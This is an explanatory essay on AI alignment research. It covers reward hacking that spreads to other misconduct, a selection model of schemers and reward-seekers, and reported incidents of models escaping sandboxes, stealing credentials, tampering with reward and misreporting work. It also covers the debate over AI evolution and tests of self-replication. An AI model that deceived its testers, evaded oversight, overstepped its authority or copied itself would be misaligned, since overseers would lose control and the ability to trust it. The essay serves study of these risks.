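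The spread to other misconduct was inconsistent. The most misaligned models trained with hints had average misconduct rates of 4.0% to 6.4% over six tests. One run that used artificial documents instead averaged 12.8%, mostly because of a single test in which a trading assistant could expand its own role by fabricating a violation by a human colleague. The model did so 65% of the time, but its average over the other five tests was only about 2.4%.

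The documents alone raised the rate of misconduct in two of the four models, before either had been rewarded for cheating. Anthropic had not seen this in its own model. The increase suggests that reading about cheating can have an effect separate from that of being rewarded for it.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They changed the tests for 103 coding problems so that correct programs would fail, and supplied hints about how to cheat. Misconduct rose alongside cheating, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat. Giving the model permission to cheat kept misconduct close to the level in those runs, though Jose and Stastny point out that Golechha's group had measured no benefit from permission.

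The researchers then tested whether a model could be given permission to cheat before reinforcement learning. They trained Llama on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to find faults in tests. The model seemed to adopt this view. Its outputs praised cheating, defended it in debates and approved of the model's own cheating answers. But after reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, its misconduct was worse than that of a model trained without the documents.

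The four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct on a scale from 0 to 1, and the five without scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Chance would put the four highest scores in the group with documents 0.8% of the time, since that is one of 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the association between cheating and misconduct that they were meant to remove. A developer who relied on the model's statements about cheating would have expected the documents to reduce misconduct.

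In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, on a wide range of coding tasks without hints or artificial documents. Both models learned to cheat and cheated more on some unfamiliar tasks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. Their misconduct scores stayed near zero on the kinds of test that Anthropic had used, apart from one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before the training. Even severe warnings against cheating, which had increased misconduct in Anthropic's experiment, had no such effect here, and the models never mentioned them.

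| Experiment | Other misconduct after learning to cheat | Effect of permission |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Widespread | Prevented it |
| Golechha and colleagues, four open models | Inconsistent, mostly low | No measurable benefit |
| Jose and Stastny, Llama 3.3 | Clear increase | Prevented it |
| Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, no hints | Almost none | Not a question, since nothing spread |

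The type of model does not fully explain these differences, because both Kimi and GPT-OSS developed broad misconduct when researchers trained them on examples of insecure code. The variety of the tasks may matter, since a model that can always use the same trick might learn a general habit of cheating, while one that needs many tricks might learn each separately. Hints and documents may also teach a model to treat "reward hacking" as a single kind of bad behaviour. The spread of misconduct is real, but its conditions are poorly understood because nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

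### The behavioral selection model

The behavioral selection model is a general account of how training affects an AI system's motives. It considers patterns inside the network that influence behaviour in some situations, such as a circuit that makes a robot reach for rubbish whenever rubbish is in view. A pattern's influence is how differently the system would act without it. One could estimate this by disabling the pattern and measuring how much the probabilities of different actions change. The central claim is that a pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes gets the pattern selected.

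Some patterns work like motives. In this model, a motive for X is a tendency to choose actions that the system predicts will lead to X. This definition does not require feelings or a long-term plan.

Consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. Its actions affect what happens later in a chain of steps:

1. The agent writes a program and a report on its work.
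2. The tests and the reward model score them, and the sum is the reward.
3. Training strengthens the patterns that led to a high reward.
4. The developers release the agent, and the strengthened patterns influence what it does in the world.

A motive can concern any part of this chain. A reward-seeker aims at the reward in step 2. A schemer aims at something that can happen only after step 4, such as a change in the world years later, and earns reward in training to keep the influence it needs until then. Other agents may have several narrower motives, such as passing every test and sounding confident, which together produce the same behaviour.

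Suppose a task has ten tests, one of which contains a mistake that makes a correct program fail it. The reward model gives 3 points for a plain, honest report and 5 for a confident one.

| Motive | Tests passed | Report | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do what the user wants and report it honestly | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Pass every test and sound confident | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Get as much reward as possible | 10 | 5 | 15 |
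| Keep influence until release, for the sake of a long-term aim | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The motive that the developers intended ranks last because the score has two flaws. The other three motives tie, so the choice between them depends on each one's prior, which is how likely it was to arise in the first place.

Suppose that the four motives begin with 90%, 9%, 0.9% and 0.1% of the influence over the agent's behaviour, in the order of the table. Each round multiplies a motive's share in proportion to its reward, so the last three grow by a factor of 15/12 = 1.25 relative to the first. After 20 rounds, that factor compounds to about 87, and the shares are 9.4%, 81.5%, 8.2% and 0.9%. The score has moved most of the influence away from the intended motive, but the other three remain in the ratio set by the prior, 90 to 9 to 1. Ordinary gradient training would probably skew the mixture further, because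 it tends to favour the more common of two tied policies.

These starting shares are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Several considerations affect them:

- Text prediction leaves a model with tendencies copied from people, and these still influence current models after reinforcement learning.
- A single general motive may take fewer parameters to represent than a mixture of many narrow ones, which favours reward-seekers and schemers.
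- Almost any long-term aim can produce a schemer. Schemers may therefore be likely as a group even if each particular aim is unlikely.
- A schemer has to work out that earning reward serves its aim. A reward-seeker can skip that step, and simple habits are faster still.
- A schemer that does nothing in training except earn reward may lose its original aim through disuse and become a reward-seeker.
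- The intended motive may be easy to learn because developers describe it to the model at length.

These influences point in different directions, and without measurements of their size the model cannot predict which motive an agent will have. Any behaviour can also be described as a large enough mixture of narrow motives, so the model makes definite predictions only when combined with assumptions about which mixtures are likely. It is more useful for checking arguments. Anyone who predicts that training will produce reward-seekers, schemers or, like Turner, a collection of narrower motives has to explain why the other motives with the same score are less likely.

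The model also implies that a desire for a high score is selected only if it leads to actions that raise the reward used in training. Suppose an agent wants the reward recorded in a log file to be high. Training will select for this motive if the agent can raise the recorded number only by passing tests. But if it learns to edit the log file without affecting the reward used in training, the edits will not help the motive to spread.

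The three tied motives matter because they lead to different behaviour after release. A reward-seeker would probably keep pursuing whatever score was available, which gives developers some control over it. A schemer would try to gain power, because power is useful for almost any long-term aim. A model with a mixture of narrow motives might or might not behave much as it did in training, depending on what those motives were.

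Developers can look for these differences before release. They might offer an agent a high reward for doing something plainly harmful and make sure that it believes the offer. A reward-seeker should accept, revealing its motive. A schemer has a reason to refuse because it needs the developers to release it, although it may misjudge when it is being tested. Penalising misbehaviour that developers detect can favour misbehaviour that they do not detect, just as Ofria's test favoured organisms that stopped copying themselves only while being tested.

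### Hacks that training never finds

Current models often miss opportunities to raise their score, although the table of motives assumes that an agent takes every one. Many models probably finish reinforcement learning without using tricks that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them. If a model would attempt a certain trick once in a million tries, and training gives it 100,000 tries, there is about a 90% chance that the trick never appears.

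In experiments on cheating, Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover cheats without hints or documents about cheating. Such documents were enough to get the two Olmo models in Golechha and colleagues' study to cheat, but the two GPT-OSS models never learned to cheat without hints in their instructions. Kimi never found the cheats in one of its sets of coding tasks.

Even models with plenty of practice at cheating can miss an easy opportunity to do it. In a test after their training, Kimi and GPT-OSS could search the computer for the file that defined their reward. They usually tried the first trick they thought of and then stopped, though the few times they found the file, they exploited it successfully. A model with a strong general tendency to pursue reward would probably have searched harder, so these models seem to have learned a collection of tricks instead.

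Also, if training penalises a model's first clumsy attempts at cheating, the model may stop trying before it reaches a subtler version that would have worked. The result then depends on the order of the attempts, which a comparison of final scores does not show.

None of this is a dependable safeguard. GPT-OSS and Kimi found their first cheats without much difficulty, and Khalifa and Khan's result shows that a few bad examples at an earlier stage can teach a model cheats it would not have found alone. More capable models can also find more cheats, as Pan and colleagues' larger networks did, so a model's good behaviour today may partly reflect its limited ability to find them.

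### A model trained to seek reward and a release that OpenAI cancelled

Anthropic has since tested what might happen if a developer made little effort to prevent reward hacking. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI*, reports that the company trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus, one of its large models, on many real training tasks with exploitable flaws. Anthropic's researchers consider this a plausible stand-in for a training run without their usual precautions.

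In simulated tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials, and attacked both internal and outside systems to get an answer key. It would also tamper with its own reward. The behavioral selection model would predict all this of a reward-seeker. But the language model also gave advice on biological weapons and ransomware when a researcher asked for it, which is harder to explain as reward-seeking. Cheating may have led to other misconduct, as in the 2025 experiment, or the training may have weakened the language model's earlier caution.

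A large model trained at large scale on many tasks did go badly wrong, which makes the near-zero scores of Kimi and GPT-OSS less reassuring. Anthropic left the flaws in place on purpose, so the result does not show that released models are like this.

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It reported that its checks before release had not detected misalignment this severe. It has since added a test deliberately misconfigured so that no permitted action leads to a solution. Biased reasoning had become less common in its successive models, probably because of changes to their training, but Anthropic warned that reducing reward hacking was becoming harder.

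Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within its authority, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision.

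Both faults could come from training that rewards an agent for finishing tasks regardless of how, though they could also have other causes. OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite some testers' misgivings. This time it had evaluations that measured the faults, and it acted on the results. Rejecting a model removes all its behaviours, including any that nobody tested, but leaves the rewards that produced them unchanged. The same faults can therefore return in the next model unless the developers also change its training.

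## The dispute over natural selection among AI systems, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI chose between whole systems when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers make a similar choice when they pick an assistant, as do programmers when they pick a model to download and adapt. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argued that such choices amount to natural selection, and that it will favour systems that act against human interests. Two philosophers, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, replied that AI systems are domesticated, like dogs. In 2026 two biologists and an AI researcher warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that AI might soon evolve outside human control.

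### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from Lewontin's three conditions and adds two claims, one about competition and one about selfishness. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems will differ, because companies, armies and private users want different things from them.
2. New systems will resemble earlier ones. Developers adapt existing models, imitate successful rivals, and reuse designs and data even when they train from scratch.
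3. Some systems will spread more than others.
4. Competition between companies and between countries will be strong enough to weaken safety measures.
5. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
6. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish.

Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that AI systems vary, inherit traits and spread unequally. Hendrycks points out that the traits that help them spread need not be good. Being useful helps a system spread, but so does merely appearing useful or being hard to switch off. A company is more likely to drop an assistant it can easily remove than one its daily operations depend on.

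The limits a company sets on its AI agent can affect how well the agent competes. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. Hendrycks expects the second agent to do better because it can do everything the first can and more. That depends on the penalties. If a breach earns £1 million and getting caught costs £20 million, breaking the law pays only when the chance of getting caught is below 5%. Above that, the extra freedom is worth nothing, and an agent that misjudges the risk will do worse than the law-abiding one.

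Hendrycks argues that competition erodes safety, and compares two chess programs as evidence. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could read. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, was stronger and could also master other games, but its decisions were much harder to explain. The comparison is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but it provides little evidence about whether the resulting systems will be selfish.

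Hendrycks uses "selfish" for behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, because their mother will then mate with him sooner. Hendrycks also says that an AI system is often behaving selfishly when it automates a task and leaves someone without a job. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, extends the term to systems that help people build more intelligent successors, if those successors happen to be harder to understand.

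Step 5 is easy to accept under such a broad definition, but the conclusion is less alarming, because a spreadsheet that replaces bookkeepers also counts as selfish. If "selfish" means resisting shutdown or seizing resources, the conclusion is alarming, but step 5 then needs much more support than the success of useful products provides.

Hendrycks also considers whether evolution might produce kindness instead, since animals often help their relatives, or others who may return the favour. He doubts that this would protect people, because AI systems more capable than humans would eventually stop needing human help.

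### More and less Darwinian processes

Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but object that those conditions are a minimum and that a process can meet them and still have little in common with the evolution of lions.

They borrow a scale from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in what he calls a Darwinian space. Each dimension is a feature that populations have to varying degrees, such as how accurately their members copy themselves, or how far their members' success depends on their own characteristics rather than luck. Populations in one region are paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution, and others are marginal. Most computer viruses are marginal because they reproduce but do not mutate.

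Boudry and Friederich find several ways in which AI development differs from the paradigm cases.

| Feature | Paradigm case | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| New variants | Small random changes | Often large, deliberate changes |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including rival companies |
| Choice of what reproduces | No one chooses | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

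They consider the last difference the most important. Random variation would matter less if someone with foresight still chose which variants to keep.

### Domesticated AI

Biologists usually define domestication by control of reproduction. Cows are domesticated because people decide which ones breed, but many biologists regard the domestication of house cats as incomplete because most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are thoroughly domesticated by this test, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-5, for example, did not arise through competition in the wild among slightly different copies of GPT-4.

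Selection under domestication can favour the opposite of selfishness. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding. This process meets all of Lewontin's conditions. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions. They say he uses the minimal definition of natural selection, which includes breeding, to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that are reliable only for blind selection, where no one chooses.

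This criticism seems right. Selection does not by itself imply that selfishness will spread, but the criticism leaves open what the selectors will reward. Boudry and Friederich do not equate domesticated with safe. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select the most lethal of several AI weapons while keeping full control of their reproduction.

A highly competitive market does not have to reward danger either. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures at the airline, and the legal costs contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although some critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

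These examples show that docility *can* win in a competitive market. But plane crashes are public and their victims are mostly customers, while the harm from an AI system may be hard to see or fall on people who never bought it, which would give customers less reason to punish the company. Boudry and Friederich mention two other differences. AI has so many uses that regulators cannot easily list the ways it might fail, and its developers understand its workings poorly. They reply to the second point that breeders worked without knowing about DNA until recently, but admit that such breeding could go wrong, as when potato varieties turned poisonous.

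Boudry and Friederich concede to Hendrycks that AI systems that had "gone feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money, would be gravely dangerous. They add that systems that escaped human control would not necessarily evolve blindly, since sufficiently intelligent ones might plan their own successors. That possibility is a reason to doubt that natural selection would shape such systems, but it does not imply that they would be harmless.

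### What selection acts on

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, has another objection. Boudry quotes him in *What Does AI Want?* as saying that in machine learning, "selection operates on parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems that have to survive. A wild animal's ancestors all lived long enough to breed, but no running copy of a chatbot has had to do anything similar. Many products also combine dozens of models that the software starts for one task and then shuts down, so it is unclear what would be trying to survive.

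This is a strong reason not to expect an instinct for self-preservation in the animal sense. Boudry goes further and says that a released model's future propagation does not depend at all on how well it deceives anyone. The GPT-4o episode counts against this, because users' ratings helped shape the next version's parameters. Flattery is not quite deception, but a convincing false answer could earn a thumbs-up in the same way. A trait can spread through successors without any copy having a stake in the outcome, because Price's definition of selection requires only that some variants contribute more than others.

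### Evolvable AI

In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry argued in *Evolvable AI* that AI may soon become evolvable, meaning that its components, learning rules and conditions of use could undergo Darwinian evolution. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Szathmáry co-wrote a standard work on the major transitions in evolution, the rare changes that created new units of selection.

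The basic requirements amount to Lewontin's conditions. In current AI, the thing copied could be a whole model, a written prompt, or an adapter, which is a small file of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. Developers can also merge the weights of two models. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that Müller and colleagues compare such exchanges to bacteria picking up antibiotic resistance genes from other bacteria.

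Müller and colleagues distinguish two settings. In a breeder scenario, people set the standard of success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, success depends on whatever helps a system persist and spread in an open environment, and human control weakens. They expect cheating, parasitism and manipulation in ecosystems, because these appeared even in very simple ecosystems such as Tierra, where parasites evolved.

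Most of their current examples belong to the breeder scenario. Programs such as Promptbreeder evolve better prompts, and AutoML-Zero evolved short programs that rediscovered basic machine learning methods. The Darwin Gödel Machine is more ambitious, because it evolves programs that write programs:

1. It picks a coding agent from an archive.
2. A language model writes a modified version of the agent.
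3. The system tests the new version on programming problems.
4. If the result is good or interesting enough, the new agent joins the archive and may become a parent.

Since the agents are programmers, improving their skill can also make them better at modifying agents. Müller and colleagues see this as a move towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that success depends largely on two sets of coding problems that people chose. He seems right on this point, because people still choose what counts as success, even though the agents search freely.

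AI could evolve faster than living things because its changes need not be random and it can pass on what it learns. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Lamarckian inheritance from Darwinian selection among existing models, and from a third process in which an AI agent decides where to direct the search for improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine mixes selection with deliberate redesign, so arguing over whether it is "really" Darwinian is unlikely to be productive.

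Müller and colleagues think a system can be dangerous without being more intelligent than people. According to The Brighter Side of News, they cite the rabies virus, which changes the behaviour of far more complex animals in ways that help it spread. They concede that experiments with self-improving AI mostly take place in closed test environments, that people still maintain the machines, and that a breeder scenario is less likely to end in catastrophe than an ecosystem.

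They make three kinds of proposal:

- **Restrict replication.** A person would have to approve any step by which a system deploys or hosts itself.
- **Treat model variants as genetic material.** Developers would record where adapters and merged models came from and review them before use.
- **Change the selection pressures.** Routine tests would make deception a disadvantage.

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institution, says that human control over reproduction must be "absolute and complete". The reason is that partial control can backfire. An antibiotic that kills most bacteria leaves the resistant ones to multiply, and an imperfect defence against self-copying software would likewise favour the copies that evade it. The comparison holds only if the survivors can reproduce and pass on whatever saved them, so trying to delete a system that cannot copy itself creates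 no such pressure.

### The exchange in PNAS

Müller and colleagues had criticised the domestication argument in their paper. Boudry answered in July 2026 with a PNAS commentary, a short version of his essay on multiplying brooms. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, but thought Müller and colleagues had overstated how close it was.

One disagreement concerns models that anyone can download. Müller and colleagues argue that thousands of users, hobbyists and competitors now copy and modify such models, a process that looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Even if a company selects for docility, a social media platform may later select for engagement, and a criminal for skill at hacking. Boudry replies that most farm animals and crops also came from many independent breeders. He argues that because breeders want different things, AI systems are less likely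 to all develop the same selfish character, and that if some breeders want harmful traits, the harm comes from human intentions.

Boudry's answer explains where the harm comes from but does not reduce it. A model that someone has bred to evade filters is dangerous whatever biologists call the process. His point about diversity is better, but if many breeders with otherwise different goals all prefer models that hold users' attention, that trait will still spread everywhere.

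Another disagreement is whether selecting AI systems for intelligence makes them harder to control. Farmers select cows for milk, which does not help a cow escape. Müller and colleagues point out that AI developers select for cognitive ability, the trait that lets people control other animals. Boudry answers that chess programs became far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, while a general agent may also be able to write software and persuade people. Boudry is right that ability alone does not supply a motive, but it does make any bad motive or careless instruction more dangerous.

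In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that a breeder's evaluation of complex AI systems will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that it judges their outward behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that deception would give AI systems leverage over people, which might help the systems gain further abilities, including reproduction, and cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves.

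Boudry accepts the point about outward behaviour but denies that it is new, since dog breeders also judged only what they could see until modern genetics arrived. He thinks language models appear to deceive because they learned from text written by people who deceive. An orchid that mimics an insect would fit his idea of biological deception, since its genes spread when the mimicry works. He finds no similar "locus of interest" in a language model, nothing that gains when someone believes a falsehood.

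The dispute about precaution is partly separate. Müller and colleagues invoke the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. They want regulators to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that caution has harms of its own, and cites countries that avoided nuclear power and suffered more deaths from air pollution. Even so, he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides are closer on policy than on theory.

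Boudry even thinks that some AI systems will probably go feral, through an accident or a malicious release. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, since parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. In a footnote, he mentions an exception, the large animals that early humans hunted to extinction, but he answers that feral AI would face well-behaved AI as well as people. That would help only if the defenders were roughly as capable as the escaped systems and remained loyal.

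### Control with a flawed measure

Breeding differs from natural selection in who, if anyone, decides what gets copied. A breeder's success also depends on how well he can measure what he wants, and the evolved programs in Avida show this better than dogs do. Ofria could delete any program that copied itself too fast, but he still bred programs that stopped copying themselves only during the test.

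In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich consider the argument that a system could hide its selfishness from its selectors. They reply that this is circular, because such a system must already be selfish. They also know of no compelling reason to expect concealment to build up over generations without the designers responding effectively. Ofria's organisms bear directly on this argument because they had no intentions to begin with, and they adapted again after he changed the test.

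Unlike an ordinary breeding programme, however, Avida let its organisms reproduce by themselves. They gained a constant advantage from copying quickly, which worked against Ofria's rule. If an AI company controls all copying, its models don't create a similar pressure, but customers and rivals can. If the market rewards flattery while a safety test penalises it, models that flatter only outside the test will do well under both.

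OpenAI controlled the copying of GPT-4o and still released an update to it that flattered users, but the same control let the company begin to withdraw the update within days. A developer that controls copying can therefore still make a bad choice, but it can reverse that choice as long as people have not already downloaded the model.

The comparison with dog breeders is only partly reassuring. Breeders could tolerate mistakes because a vicious dog bites a few people and its owner can put it down. Millions of copies of a popular model may be running with the same fault before anyone notices.

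### How strong selection among products is

Suppose that 10% of AI assistants have a habit of making themselves hard to replace, and that each of them leaves 1.2 successors for every one that an ordinary assistant leaves. If every successor inherits the habit, its share rises to 11.8% after one generation and to about 41% after ten. If companies released a new generation every four months, ten generations would take more than three years, whereas a training run can include many thousands of updates.

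Inheritance is unlikely to be perfect, and developers can work against it. If they notice and remove the habit in one in ten of the successors that would have inherited it, its share levels off at 40%. If they remove it in more than one in six, it dies out. In the Price equation, the transmission term cancels the selection term. This supports Boudry and Friederich's position, provided developers can detect the habit.

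They also say that selection "loses traction" when companies borrow from one another, because lines of descent become tangled. Borrowing makes the process less like the evolution of lions, but it can help a trait to spread. Suppose developers remove the habit in exactly one in six cases, which would be enough to make it fade away without borrowing. If one in twenty successors of ordinary assistants acquires it from a rival, the habit's share settles at about 39%.

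Products also succeed for reasons that have little to do with their traits. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology, and notes that Microsoft's monopoly protected Internet Explorer for years. Users eventually left because of the browser's faults. With only a few large companies, one lucky deal or bad investment can outweigh many small differences between products, so market selection among leading models is probably weak and noisy. It may be much stronger among prompts, adapters and modified open models, which are numerous and easy to copy.

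Yet a weak market process can have strong effects if developers anticipate it. Once OpenAI made users' ratings part of the reward, a single training update could make a chatbot as flattering as many generations of commercial competition would have. Developers' foresight makes AI development less Darwinian, but it can also speed up the move towards whatever sells. Step 4 of Hendrycks's argument is therefore more plausible than a count of product generations would suggest, but the traits that spread will be those that customers and companies reward, which may or may not be selfish.

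### Questions of fact and questions of definition

Some of these disagreements would survive even if everyone had the same evidence, because they concern the use of a word.

| Question | Type | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is breeding a form of natural selection? | Definition | An agreed usage; both sides accept that breeding meets Lewontin's conditions |
| Is a product selfish if it spreads at people's expense without any aim? | Definition | An agreed usage |
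| Can a language model deceive without interests of its own? | Mostly definition | An agreed usage, though how consistently it misleads people is a matter of fact |
| Do customers and regulators reward docility? | Fact | Comparing the success of products that differ in it |
| Do developers detect harmful traits before they copy a model? | Fact | Comparing tests before release with behaviour afterwards |
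| Does greater ability make models harder to control? | Fact | Testing models of different ability under the same controls |
| Do AI systems reproduce without permission, and do their copies vary? | Fact | Experiments and monitoring |

The line between breeders and ecosystems is a definition too, but regulators would need to apply it to actual systems. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction and complain that nobody can yet measure it. They propose that an assessor check five things:

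- whether a system can create new copies or instances of itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or weights persist in later versions
- whether it can change them
- whether rewards, sales or survival favour some versions over others
- whether it has access to the outside world, such as a browser or rented computers

Developers of powerful agents would also record the ancestry of all these parts. Rana and Singh would forbid agents from obtaining cloud computers or deploying themselves without supervision. But they do not say how much copying, change or selection is too much, and an office assistant that rewrites its own notes and uses a browser might already have several of the five properties.

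## AI systems that copy or redesign themselves: tests and models, 2024 to 2026

Rana and Singh's first check is whether an AI system can copy itself, which researchers have tested since 2024. There is also some evidence on heredity and where new variants come from.

### Tests of copying

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models made running copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. The weights of such models are easy to get, but a commercial model would have to obtain its own weights, find a computer to run on, pay for it and keep running without its owners noticing.

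The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) tests these abilities separately, in a closed environment with simulated banks and cloud companies. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and on the hardest versions in 9 of the 20. The score is the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so if the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 6.7% of the time will score 50%.

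The models were good at renting cloud computers. They failed the test that imitated a bank's identity check, and they struggled to set up copies that kept running or to obtain realistically protected weights. Passing every test would not have shown that a model could do the whole job. If a job has 20 steps that each work 90% of the time, and one failure ends the attempt, it succeeds only 12% of the time. The AI Security Institute therefore does not treat success on the parts as proof that a model can replicate, though it does treat failure on a necessary part as evidence that it can't.

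Some failures may not have come from a lack of ability. Models reported finishing tasks they had not started, skipped parts that seemed unethical, or identified the setting as a simulation and refused to continue. A model that attempted the whole task might therefore score higher.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that models' success rates on the AI Security Institute's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The Institute cautioned that the gains appeared only in controlled, simplified environments. It thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence yet that any had tried to replicate spontaneously.

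A very large model needs a data centre, where its owners can switch it off. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, asked whether smaller models could do without one. They work at Anthropic, and published three main results in October:

- A model with 26 billion parameters ran on 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, with a piece of the model on each box. It produced 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, per second, so a 500-word answer would take about half an hour.
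- A model with 9 billion parameters managed to get an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware.
- GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese open-weight model, copied itself to all eight machines in a simulated network in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but could not complete the sequence.

With only five trials, four successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Zhou and Freeman also forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if past rates of improvement continued. They expected such a model to spread slowly, taking days to double its number of copies, but to be hard to eliminate because it could not be shut down centrally.

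The tests were easier than real conditions. *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the researchers had removed some security steps. According to *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026), the researchers called the results an upper bound and wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, as saying that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers' own software started the models and that the researchers had instructed the models to spread.

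The experiment shows that GLM-5.2 could carry out a long series of steps without help, which RepliBench could not show because it tested tasks separately. Kurtzer is right that this does not prove a model would spread on its own initiative or across protected machines.

Security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* raised a different doubt about an earlier study, saying that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably attract attention. This argument is good for the largest models but weaker for small models on unmonitored household devices.

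Copying alone would not make these models evolve, because every copy would have the same weights. But the copies in Anthropic's tests could also inherit notes. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Notes can differ between copies and affect how well the copies spread, so they could supply the variation that the weights lack.

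### Traits passed on through unrelated data

New models can also inherit traits from older ones through training data, because developers often train models on text written by other models. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that traits can pass from one model to another even when the data are unrelated to those traits.

In one experiment, researchers instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. When they asked this second model for its favourite animal, it named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect also occurred with computer code and written reasoning. It generally disappeared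 when the two models had different base models.

An invented model with two settings, u and v, shows why the shared starting point matters. The model's preference for owls is 3u + v, the number it writes is u + 2v, and both settings start at 0.

1. Training the first copy to like owls moves its settings in the direction that raises the liking fastest, say to u = 0.3 and v = 0.1. Its liking for owls is now 1. As a side effect, it writes 0.5 instead of 0.
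2. The second copy starts from 0 and 0 and trains only to write 0.5. One step of gradient descent, with a step size of 0.1, takes it to u = 0.1 and v = 0.2, where it does so exactly.
3. The second copy's liking for owls has risen to 0.5, although its training never mentioned them.

If a liking for owls had lowered the number instead, learning to write the lower number would still have raised the liking. In this simple case, imitation can never lower the liking. A model with a different starting point may connect numbers and owls differently, so learning the same numbers could raise or lower its liking.

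Developers who build each new model on the same base as the last may therefore pass on traits that no filter can find in the data. Data from an unrelated model are less likely to pass on hidden traits, but they can still pass on habits that are visible in the text. Khalifa and Khan's models, for example, learned to cheat from another model's worked answers.

### How much of new models AI writes

AI is supplying more of the variation in new models, but people still do most of the selecting. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. Its control over new models is limited, because gradient descent still sets a language model's weights, and people decide which training runs get computing power and which models to release. Programs such as the Darwin Gödel Machine give AI more direct control.

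### A branching tree of designs

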